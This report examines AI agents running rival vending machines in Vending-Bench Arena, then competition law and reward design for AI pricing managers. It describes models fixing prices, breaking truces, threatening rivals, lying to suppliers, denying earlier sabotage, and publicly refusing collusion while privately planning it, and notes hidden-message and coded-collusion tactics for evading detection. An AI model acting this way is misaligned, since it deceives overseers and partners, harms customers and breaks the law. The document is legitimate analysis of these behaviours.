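Agents that can't exchange messages have to find a shared high price by trial and error, or by luck. In a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, language-model agents that run rival vending machines can email each other, and during 2026 several proposed a shared high price this way. Some agreements held, but at least one lasted about a day.

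The Arena also resembles an AI manager's job more closely than the pricing experiments do, because each agent buys stock, bargains with suppliers and answers complaints as well as setting prices.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built the Arena on top of a solo test. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo test, in which an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a single vending machine. The agent looks for wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, and moves goods from storage into the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. If the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

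In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade with each other. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so undercutting a rival brings in a lot of sales. In the July round, the agents knew that their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine, as Inc. Russia reports. They could also complain to a simulated management, but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), it sent the same automated reply every time and never stepped in.

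### Profit or rank?

The Arena's value as evidence about peer-relative rewards depends on the goal Andon Labs gave the agents. In the solo version, Andon Labs clearly tells the agent that only its own bank balance at the end of the year counts, which is a peer weight (θ) of zero. For the Arena, Andon Labs writes that "all scoring is individual". That rules out a team score, but individual scores can still be used to rank the agents.

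At least one round ranked the agents. The Arena instructions told them that they were competing with the other machines at the location, and threatened underperformers with shutdown. *Andon Labs*, a web page about that company's part in Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes these instructions from Anthropic's report on the tests, *System Card* (2026). TechRepublic describes each model's mission in the July round as making more money than the others, but doesn't quote the instructions.

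A threat of shutdown isn't quite the same as θ = 1. It comes close when only one of two agents can survive, because each must beat the other. But if two of four agents survive, the two leaders can agree on a high price and both be safe, provided the other two stay behind. An agent that is far ahead also has no reason to hurt its rivals.

The Arena shows how agents behave when they pursue profit and know they have competitors. In some rounds, they also had an incentive to rank highly. To isolate the effect of a peer-relative reward, Andon Labs would have to run the same models twice, scoring them once on profit and once on rank.

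### From February to September

| Results published in 2026 | Agents in the Arena | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and three rivals | Opus 4.6 organised one |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed them, Opus 4.8 accepted some, GPT-5.5 accepted none |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined them in all six games |
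| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

The Claude models come from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI, Kimi from Moonshot AI and Grok from xAI.

In February, Opus 4.6 got rival AI vending machine operators to fix prices, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes the model as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and months later denied having done so.

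Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened agents that dropped below the agreed price. It told one of them that Opus 4.8 and another rival had far deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war. Fish and colleagues found that concern about price wars in their agents' private plans contributed to high prices, whereas Opus 4.8 sent its threat directly to the rival it wanted to deter.

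Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in five Arena runs. In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This difference is not decisive, because a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and even allowing for that, its rate of emails about coordination was more than twice as high.

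Fable 5 proposed cartels but still finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which refused every offer. An agent outside a cartel can profit from it by charging slightly less than the members, much as the DeepSeek agents in Lee's experiment earned more than the Gemini agents that kept prices up. But Fable 5 also did worse than an older Claude model when it ran a machine alone, so it may just have been worse at running the business.

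In July, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The counts don't show how many truces each model had entered, so Opus 5 wasn't necessarily the least reliable.

Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 last with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs lists Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 on its solo leaderboard, although TechRepublic and Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* both present it as the result of this contest. When each model ran alone, Opus 5 earned more than Sol, which averaged $9,619. Opus 5, which broke the most promises, therefore did slightly worse against its rivals than its solo results would suggest, but results vary enough between runs that this could be chance.

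By contrast, no model colluded in the most recent round, which Andon Labs published on 24 September. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. If collusion had been equally likely in July and September, a split of six out of six games in July and none out of four in September would have had about a 1-in-200 chance of occurring.

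The improvement was real, then, and probably came from the models. If Andon Labs kept the scoring the same, as seems likely, the new generation of models made more difference than anything in the reward. But the improvement was narrow, because all three models lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen do so.

The agents still made money without cartels. The three September balances add up to about $26,500, compared with $17,600 in July. Better buying could explain the whole increase, so final balances are a bad guide to whether collusion is profitable or what it costs customers. An agent that refuses to fix prices may still charge well above the competitive benchmark. Opus 4.8 kept its Coke far above its rivals' price even after sales stopped, because of its "premium positioning" strategy.

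### One cent below the floor

The best-known broken pact came from the July round. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 a bottle wholesale, for less than $2.15. Its rivals agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched Sol's price. Sol then complained to management that Opus 5 had broken the price floor, and demanded that management intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it.

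A manager that wanted its rivals to lose would have made that price cut. To see whether a manager that cared only about profit would have done the same, suppose 30 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly between the machines when prices are equal.

- While all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50 a day.
- On the day of the cut, Sol sells all 30 bottles and earns $19.20, which is $12.70 more.
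- If both rivals then match $2.14 and nobody goes lower, each agent earns $6.40 a day, so the cut costs Sol 10 cents a day from then on.

At that rate, the loss takes 127 days to exceed the gain. If the rivals had dropped to $1.50 instead, Sol would have lost $6.50 a day, and the loss would have exceeded the gain within two days. So whether the cut made sense for a profit-only manager depends on the response it expected, and Sol may have guessed, correctly, that Opus 5 would only match it. The petrol stations in Green and colleagues' example deter cuts by matching them instantly, but in the Arena the match came a day late, which gave Sol time to make a large gain.

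If Sol's reward is its own profit minus the average of its rivals' profits, a price cut raises that reward from zero to $19.20 for a day. The reward then returns to zero, whether the rivals match the cut or start a price war.

### What the theory predicts about promises

When three managers sell identical goods and each subtracts θ times its rivals' average profit from its own, the same reasoning as for two managers gives a critical discount factor of (2 + θ)/3. This is 0.67 for profit-only managers (θ = 0) and 1 at θ = 1. Agents that reprice daily and aim for a high year-end balance have a discount factor close to 1, so by this measure profit-only agents should have kept their pacts.

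But every manager knows which day the year ends. A profit-only manager that trusts its rivals to keep their word should wait until that day to cheat, when they can no longer retaliate. If the rivals expect that, they will cheat a day earlier, the manager will cheat earlier still, and in strict theory the agreement unravels back to the first day. A manager in the Arena could therefore break an agreement because it has reasoned carefully about profit. That probably doesn't explain Sol's cut, because it came right after the agreement and, according to Dagens, early in the game.

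At θ = 1 the rewards sum to zero, so no agreement can benefit every manager, and no manager should believe another's promise. A manager might still make promises in the hope that a naive rival will keep its price high, because it gains more by undercutting a rival that charges $2.15 than one that charges $1.60. Dagens reports that Opus 5's reasoning logs contain this plan, and that it offered truces it intended to break immediately to drain its rivals' cash.

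Draining a rival's cash can also raise a manager's own profit, because other businesses can win a bankrupt rival's customers for the rest of the year. Most of the conduct that looks like sabotage is ambiguous in the same way. Opus 4.6 steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, which raised their costs. A rival with higher costs has to charge more, and that sends customers to Opus 4.6's machine at no expense to its own business, so a manager with θ = 0 also has a reason to do it.

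Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler, offered rivals discounts if they charged the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had planned something similar, writing that it would lock a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". These schemes do more to raise the rival's price than to harm the rival, and a manager at θ = 1 would not benefit from a high price that also benefited its rival.

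The agreements that held are harder to reconcile with θ = 1. In at least one run, Opus 4.8 kept an agreement that, by its own account, both its partners also kept. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6's cartel included all three of its competitors, so the members had no outsider to gain from. Agents that cared only about the difference between their balances would have had no reason to join. The evidence fits agents that mostly want money and sometimes treat the game as a contest, which is roughly what they seem to have been instructed to do.

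### No penalties and no real customers

Agents in the Arena faced no penalty for breaking promises or fixing prices beyond their rivals' response. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether it could be reported, since the game included a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and decided that price coordination wasn't against the rules. In another case it turned down a proposal because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8 refused such offers out of fear of the consequences, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons. If that's right, the July results might have been considerably different if management had fined even a few agents.

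TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors anyway and suggested that the agents divide the products among themselves. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered in the same run whether an agreement could pass as "market stabilization".

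That phrase also shows that Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs says Opus 4.8 often knew too. An agent that believes its customers don't exist may fix prices and break promises to rivals in ways it never would in a real shop. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers accept that the models knew, and regard the results as closer to a set of observations than a firm comparison between models. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't think the models' awareness makes the results irrelevant. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that current models can.

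His argument is a reasonable warning, but the Arena is a weak basis for a forecast. There were few games, each round changes several models at once, and agents in the same game react to each other, so one talkative model can make the others look worse. Within a few months, GPT-5.5 never accepted a cartel, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one and GPT-6 Sol took no part in any, so an owner who tested one version would have learned little about the next.

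Written messages, unlike prices, show researchers what the agents proposed and how they replied, but the messages may be misleading. NeuronFeed, a news-summary site, describes a case in which Fable 5 answered a cartel invitation by writing that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

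## When coordination between AI managers breaks competition law

American and European law forbids firms from agreeing on prices but lets them watch a rival's prices and follow them. A human shopkeeper who turned down a cartel but matched its prices, as Fable 5 planned to do, would generally stay within the law. Whether AI managers break the law therefore depends much more on how they arrived at a high price than on how high it is.

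### Why matching a rival's price is lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American cartel law of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read this as a ban on agreements between competitors to limit competition, and the Supreme Court has described such an agreement as a "meeting of minds". Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that high prices are legal, and so is the scheme of rewards and punishments that sustains them. The violation lies in how firms set up the scheme, and successful cases almost always include evidence that they communicated.

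Judge Stephen Breyer explained the reason in a 1988 case. He didn't think silent coordination was desirable, but he saw no remedy that a court could enforce, since no firm can set prices while ignoring how its competitors will react. Courts also struggle to recognise such coordination. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, the first may have been inviting the second to collude, or both may have paid more for fuel.

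Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate through some contact that falls short of an agreement. According to Hogan Lovells' *Künstliche Intelligenz als Preissetzer*, the underlying principle is that competitors must make their decisions independently. A firm may still adapt to its rivals' observed or expected prices, even if they all end up charging more than the competitive benchmark. British law has the same two categories.

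### Managers that only watch each other's prices

Harrington concludes that firms don't violate section 1 if their pricing software learns to collude using only ordinary market data, because the programs haven't communicated and the people who installed them didn't foresee the result. He also doubts that a program can take part in a meeting of minds, citing the philosopher John Searle's example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language.

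That last argument looks weaker for language models, which write out plans about what their rivals expect. But the conclusion holds without it, because two human managers who understand each other perfectly are also within the law if they coordinate only through their prices.

European lawyers are debating the same problem. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) treats price coordination by self-learning software without human input as a gap in Article 101. In *Autonomization and Antitrust*, Thomas asks whether an outcome can count as a concerted practice if no natural person had any part in it.

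The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may be able to use a market investigation to remedy problems in a market where firms coordinate, without having to prove that they reached any understanding, according to its *AI and collusion* (2026). Such an investigation looks at how the market works and doesn't have to find that anyone broke the law.

A price can also serve as a message. Suppose a manager ends its prices in 15 to propose a floor of $2.15, and its rival learns to reply in the same way. Harrington accepts that programs would break the law if they coordinated through arbitrary messages unrelated to competition. Those last digits would probably count as such messages, but someone would have to notice them before the law could be enforced.

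### Managers that exchange messages

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor in Vending-Bench Arena and its rivals accepted, which section 1 would prohibit if a court treated an agent's promise as its firm's. Sol immediately cut its price, but that wouldn't have undone the violation, because an agreement to fix prices is unlawful even if nobody keeps it. Agents may also make such proposals outside tests. *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) describes reports that agents proposed a cartel on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

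Courts and regulators seem likely to hold the firm responsible. An American appeals court ruled in 1983 that a company can be criminally liable for its employees' antitrust violations even if they acted against express instructions. If courts treat AI agents the same way, a line in the prompt that forbids price-fixing won't protect the owner.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant working under the firm's control. In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if their agent does something illegal. That guidance covers consumer law, but the law firm Bristows applies the same standard to agents that coordinate prices, including agents that someone else designed.

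A proposal to collude can also create legal risk when it goes unanswered. Harrington notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition", against firms that invited a rival to collude and got no provable acceptance. If a firm takes part in discussions about future prices and stays in the market, European courts presume that it has used what it learned. A clear refusal like Fable 5's would help its owner, although the private plan to match prices could count against it.

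Agents can also hide what they tell each other, which makes an agreement between them much harder to prove but no less illegal. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents that weren't allowed to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

### Managers that use one supplier's pricing system

Competitors can coordinate through a shared supplier without contacting each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Whether it is illegal usually depends on what the firms know and whose data the supplier uses.

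In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and they didn't allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The court held that separate licences for the same software didn't by themselves restrain trade in hotel rooms.

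The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, concerned pooled data. Under the settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage could not use competing landlords' nonpublic data when recommending rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. An AI manager that reads rivals' public prices doesn't need such nonpublic data.

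State laws go further. California's *AB 325*, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The definition, quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability*, covers any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The data can be public (Alston & Bird, 2025). An earlier version would have banned pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

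AB 325 may matter more for how it changes lawsuits than for its ban on common algorithms, which still requires a conspiracy. In federal court, plaintiffs generally have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. In California, they now only have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*. More cases should therefore reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand a firm's prompts and logs, though plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement to win.

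AB 325 also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price that a common algorithm recommends, even without a conspiracy. In the Arena, Opus 5 threatened a price war against rivals that wouldn't charge the prices it specified. A threat like that could count as coercion if the firms used the same pricing system, but no court has decided such a case.

*AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, notes that New York's 2025 law is stricter but covers only residential rents. It applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly follow rent recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several owners.

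Under EU law, courts can infer coordination from a platform's message to its users. In the *Eturas* case (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system messaged the agencies that used it to announce a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. If an AI manager reads a supplier's notices, a court could treat its owner as knowing about them even if no person has seen them.

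An investigation may soon test the UK's rules. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that in March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar. The CMA warns firms that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a rival's confidential information, even if nobody has told them that it does.

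### Managers that are copies of one model

Two firms might rent the same language model from an AI company and run it with separate prompts and memories. The AI company doesn't set their prices or pool their data, so this is more like two shops hiring graduates of the same business school than like RealPage.

In a 2017 statement that Harrington quotes, the Justice Department accepted that rivals' prices might align if they unknowingly bought software with identical algorithms, but said that adopting the software independently was unlikely to lead to antitrust liability. So if the Gemini agents in Lee's experiment had worked for real shops, their identical opening price of $3.00 wouldn't have proved an agreement.

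Coordination that no human planned could still lead to a lawsuit in California. If two firms rent the same model to read competitors' prices and recommend their own, it might meet the state's definition of a common pricing algorithm, although the firms could argue that they use different methods if their prompts differ. Identical prices could then help make a conspiracy look plausible.

The idea of a meeting of minds is also hard to apply to copies of the same AI manager. Two copies may each charge a high price because each expects the other to do the same. They understand each other better than most cartel members do, but because neither has sent a message, their conduct looks like lawful parallel pricing under current American law.

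### Harrington's ban on certain pricing rules

Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms that support high prices by rewarding and punishing rivals. Courts police communication because they can't see a human manager's strategy, but they can inspect software or at least test it, so the law could target the pricing rule itself.

For a simple algorithm such as Q-learning, an expert could read the strategy from its table of estimates. For a neural network, the expert would feed in different rival prices, hold costs and demand fixed, and record the responses. To decide which properties to ban, researchers would run simulations that produce both collusion and competition. They would look for properties that appear only in the collusive runs, then repeat the simulations with those properties forbidden to see whether prices fall.

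Harrington thinks this can work because the useful features of pricing software are mostly different from the harmful ones. The software helps a firm by estimating demand, adjusting prices quickly when costs change and tailoring them to customers, and none of these requires punishing a rival.

He judges a ban by how much more often it catches collusive algorithms than competitive ones. Suppose a test flags 90% of collusive algorithms and 10% of competitive ones, a ratio of nine to one. If 50 of 1,000 algorithms are collusive, it flags 45 of them and also 95 competitive ones, so about two thirds of the flagged algorithms are competitive. A test that sounds accurate could therefore lead to accusations against many innocent firms if collusion is rare.

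Testing with a forced price cut would probably produce many errors because, as den Boer and colleagues object, ordinary competitors match price cuts too. The ban would also miss naive collusion. If a firm uses a language model, an expert would have to test the firm's whole system, including the prompt, rather than the model alone.

Harrington's best answer is that nobody has yet researched which properties to ban, and that a clear test would also let firms check their own software. He suggests the FTC could enforce the ban under section 5, which doesn't require an agreement. This seems more realistic than stretching section 1, though courts might not accept such a broad use of section 5.

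### Whether the law has a gap at all

Some sceptics think existing law is enough because software has to be told to collude. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019) sets out the sceptics' argument. Algorithms that follow a programmed model need instructions about which high price to aim for and how to punish a rival. Programmers at competing firms would find it hard to coordinate those instructions without talking, and the code would be evidence. American prosecutors won such a case against a poster seller in *U.S. v. Topkins* (2015). The argument works well for that kind of software, but learning algorithms and language models can reach high prices without collusive instructions.

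Sethi (2026) goes further in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that existing law already covers tacit collusion by algorithms. He argues that the assumptions that justify tolerating it among humans don't apply to software. The review *Algorithmic collusion* supports part of his argument. It explains that authorities tolerate tacit collusion because they think it is rare, hard to detect and hard to remedy. But software may be better at colluding than people are, and authorities can test it in a simulated market. They can also order a firm to stop using the software, whereas people can't forget how to collude once they have learned.

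These are good reasons to change the rule, but they don't show that it has changed. Section 1 still requires an agreement. To accept Sethi's theory, a judge would have to find an agreement in behaviour that courts have almost always called independent when humans do it.

Schrepel (2020), in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law*, thinks academics have exaggerated the problem. He counted 141 academic articles on algorithmic collusion since 2017, but a search of a legal database for the phrase found no cases. In his view, software only gives firms a new way to do what cartels have always done, and lawyers will have no trouble assigning liability to the user, the developer or someone else. He wants authorities to use their resources on harm they can already measure.

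The lack of cases is weak evidence, however, because people rarely sue over conduct that is legal. Assigning liability also doesn't help if nobody has broken the law. *Algorithmic collusion* replies that humans who collude tacitly know what they are doing, whereas an algorithm may collude without anybody having intended it. The German petrol study has since provided some of the field evidence Schrepel asked for. But his point about priorities is still reasonable, because that study is disputed and remains most of the evidence that independent pricing software has raised prices in a real market.

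Regulators have started watching the problem but have not changed the cartel rules. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* describes four British regulators assessing whether their existing powers cover agents that exchange pricing signals. According to the German federal government (Bundesregierung), the country's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, discussed AI and competition with industry experts in June 2025. A German expert commission on the subject published its final report, Podszun, Bendes and colleagues' *Abschlussbericht*, in April 2026. German firms remain subject to Article 101 and a national ban on the same conduct.

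### Fines for a manager that can't go to prison

In the UK, a person involved in a cartel can face a fine, disqualification as a director or a criminal conviction. These penalties don't deter an AI manager. *Algorithmic collusion* doubts that inadvertent collusion by software could be a crime, so they may not deter the manager's owner much either. The penalty therefore has to be financial, and has to affect either the manager's reward or the owner who chose it.

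In the two-firm market, colluding earns each firm $13,900 a week more than competing, or about $722,000 a year. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that an authority catches the firms, fines them both and makes them compete from then on. A manager rewarded on profit gains from colluding whenever

yearly gain > chance of detection × fine.

Here the fine would have to exceed $7.2 million. The manager's patience doesn't affect this threshold if the firm pays as soon as the authority catches it, because an impatient manager discounts later gains and later fines equally.

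| Yearly chance of detection | Fine needed if θ = 0 | Fine needed if θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14.4 million | $46.8 million |
| 10% | $7.2 million | $23.4 million |
| 20% | $3.6 million | $11.7 million |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $4.7 million |

The maximum British fine is 10% of annual turnover. Each firm's turnover in this example is $6.5 million, so it would pay at most $650,000, less than it gains in a year. The example exaggerates the problem because production costs nothing, which makes the gain large compared with turnover. For a petrol station that gains 3.2 cents on a litre priced at €1.40, a 10% fine would cancel more than four years of gains. Even that fine would be smaller than the total gains if detection takes ten years on average.

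Alston & Bird report that California's SB 763, signed together with AB 325, allows criminal fines of up to $6 million. In the example, a $6 million fine would deter the manager only if the yearly chance of detection were above 12%.

Damages can deter more than fines because they grow the longer collusion lasts. In the two-firm market, customers pay about $83,000 a week more than they would at the competitive price. American law lets victims of a cartel recover three times their loss, so each firm would owe about $125,000 for every week of collusion, nine times what it gained. If the damages covered the whole period, even a one-in-eight chance of paying them would be enough to deter collusion. But customers can recover damages only if the conduct was illegal, and it is legal for managers only to watch each other's prices, so the expected penalty for doing that is zero.

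A peer weight makes ordinary fines less effective. If both firms pay the same fine, the reward of a manager with θ = 0.5 falls by only half that amount, because its rival's fine adds to its reward. The manager also has more to gain from colluding, since the price war it avoids would be fiercer. Together these effects more than triple the fine needed to deter collusion. But a peer weight strengthens the incentive to confess in return for leniency. If one firm reports the cartel and only its rival pays $7.2 million, the reporting manager's reward rises by $3.6 million. The CMA now offers leniency to firms that confess to exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, but an AI manager could use it only if its owner let it contact the authorities.

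Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose an AI manager sets prices weekly with a discount factor of 0.95 per week, and the firm pays its fine two years after detection. The manager would give a $7.2 million fine no more weight than one of about $35,000 paid immediately. Few human executives are that impatient, though they might also care too little about the distant future. If the manager's reward is each week's operating profit, it may never include the fine. The owner may also have replaced the manager by the time the fine is due.

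A manager that does take the fine into account might hide collusion instead of avoiding it. With a $10 million fine and a 10% yearly chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million a year, which is enough to deter it. If coded messages cut that chance to 5%, the expected penalty falls to $500,000 and collusion becomes profitable again. The manager could also stop sending messages and coordinate through prices, which would remove the penalty. Customers would still benefit if the managers found it harder to collude without messages.

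Taking back the profit isn't enough to deter violations. Mondaq's *German competition authority deploys novel profit skimming power for the first time* describes a February 2026 decision that ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million gained from allegedly unlawful rules on its sellers' prices. Amazon can appeal, and the case didn't involve a cartel. A firm that loses only what it gained is no worse off than if it had obeyed the law, so an AI manager rewarded for profit would still break the law if it had any chance of not being caught.

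### Liability for choosing the reward

Owners who set prices through an AI manager might try to soften competition by the reward they give it. In the earlier price-setting market, an owner who chose θ = −1/3 without consulting anybody would raise prices but probably not violate section 1, even if the owner expected the rival to do the same, because one firm's choice isn't an agreement. It is also legal for a person to raise a price in the hope that competitors will follow.

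Harrington's defence of firms assumes that their managers didn't foresee collusion. That assumption is harder to make now that an owner can read experiments in which particular models and prompts led to high prices. But foresight alone doesn't turn independent choices into an agreement. It would matter more under section 5 of the FTC Act, where the FTC could argue that deploying a reward known to produce collusion is an unfair method of competition, though there is no established rule to that effect.

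Two owners who agreed to give their managers a negative θ would be fixing prices indirectly, and they couldn't defend themselves by saying that the software chose the prices. The owners wouldn't have to meet, because an investor with shares in both firms, or a supplier that built the same θ into every client's system, could pass the agreement between them. Publishing the reward so that rivals can respond to it, as in Salcedo's model, could look like an invitation to collude.

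A positive θ also carries legal risks. A manager rewarded for its rival's losses may sell below cost to drive the rival out. American law can treat this as illegal predatory pricing if the firm is likely to recover its losses by charging more later, and EU law restricts it for dominant firms. The rival's lawyers could then use an instruction to maximise the gap between the two firms' profits as evidence.

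## How to reward an AI manager so that it competes

Competition law usually applies after an AI manager has set its prices, but whoever chooses the manager's reward can influence those prices beforehand. The table compares five possible rewards, assuming that each manager pursues its reward exactly.

| Reward | Prices | Collusion | Effect on rivals | Who has a reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
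| Own profit | At the competitive benchmark or above | Easy for patient managers | The manager harms them only if that is profitable | Most owners |
| Own profit minus named rivals' profit | Below the benchmark, unless the managers collude | Harder, but only a weight near 1 stops patient managers | The manager gains from harming them | Competition authorities, and owners in a few markets |
| Own profit minus a broad index | Almost the same as with own profit | Almost no change | Almost no change | Owners who want a less noisy reward |
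| Rank among peers | Near cost with two equal firms | Depends on how many managers can win | The manager gains most from harming its closest competitor | Owners and suppliers who choose between managers |
| Own profit minus a penalty for high prices or illegal conduct | Closer to the benchmark | Less profitable | No extra reason to harm them | Authorities, and owners who expect to pay for violations |

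Owners have little reason to choose the rewards that would help customers most. In markets where firms set prices, an owner often does better by adding some of the rival's profit to the reward than by subtracting it. An authority would have more reason to want a positive peer weight (θ), and might demand one from firms it had caught in a cartel.

Rank is an extreme kind of peer comparison because a lead of $1 counts as much as a lead of $1 million, whereas Lundgren's scheme pays more for a bigger lead. Suppose a manager is $50,000 behind its only rival with a month left. A safe plan would earn an extra $20,000. A gamble has a 20% chance of earning an extra $60,000 and an 80% chance of losing $100,000. The gamble loses $68,000 on average, but it is the only way to finish first, so a manager that cares only about rank would take it.

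### Benchmarks a manager can and cannot influence

Subtracting a benchmark from the manager's profit changes its choices only if those choices affect the benchmark.

The earlier price-setting market shows the difference. Two shops with no costs sell similar products. Each shop's sales equal 1 − its own price + half its rival's price, and one unit of profit is worth $1 million a year. Manager 1's rival charges 0.67, and Manager 1 can match that price or cut its own to 0.50. Similar shops in distant towns earn $400,000 a year on average.

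| Manager 1's reward | At a price of 0.67 | At a price of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit | $444,000 | $417,000 |
| Own profit minus the distant shops' average | $44,000 | $17,000 |
| Own profit minus the rival's profit | $0 | $28,000 |

Subtracting the distant shops' average takes $400,000 off both figures, so the manager still prefers the higher price. If a recession halves that average, both figures rise by $200,000 and the manager's choice stays the same. Subtracting the rival's profit reverses the choice, because the price cut costs the manager's firm $28,000 and the rival $56,000.

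In general, when a manager changes its price,

change in reward = change in own profit − θ × change in the benchmark.

If the manager can't move the benchmark, the last term is zero and θ makes no difference. An owner can then use a weight of 1 to remove noise without giving up any profit, but customers gain nothing from it.

A manager can influence some benchmarks that look safe. Subtracting the rival's profit from the previous period doesn't prevent this, because a price cut today lowers the benchmark for the next period. For a manager with discount factor δ, the delay only reduces the effective weight from θ to δθ, or from 0.5 to 0.475 if δ is 0.95. Similarly, if the owner excuses a rise in local warehouse rents, a large firm can push rents up by taking space that it doesn't need, which also raises its rival's costs.

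A less noisy reward could also help a learning algorithm discover that high prices are profitable, but it might just as easily reveal that undercutting is, so the effect on prices is hard to predict.

### Simulations that reward a manager for its rival's success

Researchers have changed the reward of pricing algorithms in a few simulations, mostly to make the algorithms value a rival's success. *Beyond Human Intervention* trained a newcomer against an established firm whose algorithm had stopped learning. The newcomer learned to exploit the other firm when rewarded only for its own profit, but the market settled on a collusive outcome when the reward also gave some weight to the other firm's market share. A manager with that second reward gains when customers go to its rival, so it has a reason to keep its own price high.

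The experiment built on *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* by Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023). They took Q-learning algorithms from three earlier studies, trained them, stopped their learning, and put each one in a market with a program they call the attacker. The attacker tried different prices, recorded how the algorithm responded, and worked out which sequence of prices would earn it the most. It needed at most 1,753 periods to map the algorithm's responses, a tiny fraction of the time Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed to settle.

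Rocher and colleagues then changed the attacker's objective from its own profit to the average of both firms' profits, which corresponds to θ = −1.

| Source of the trained algorithm | Attacker pursues own profit: attacker's profit | Attacker pursues own profit: algorithm's profit | Attacker pursues shared profit: each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.600 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.243 | 0 | 0.091 |
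| Calvano and colleagues | 0.363 | 0.229 | 0.255 |

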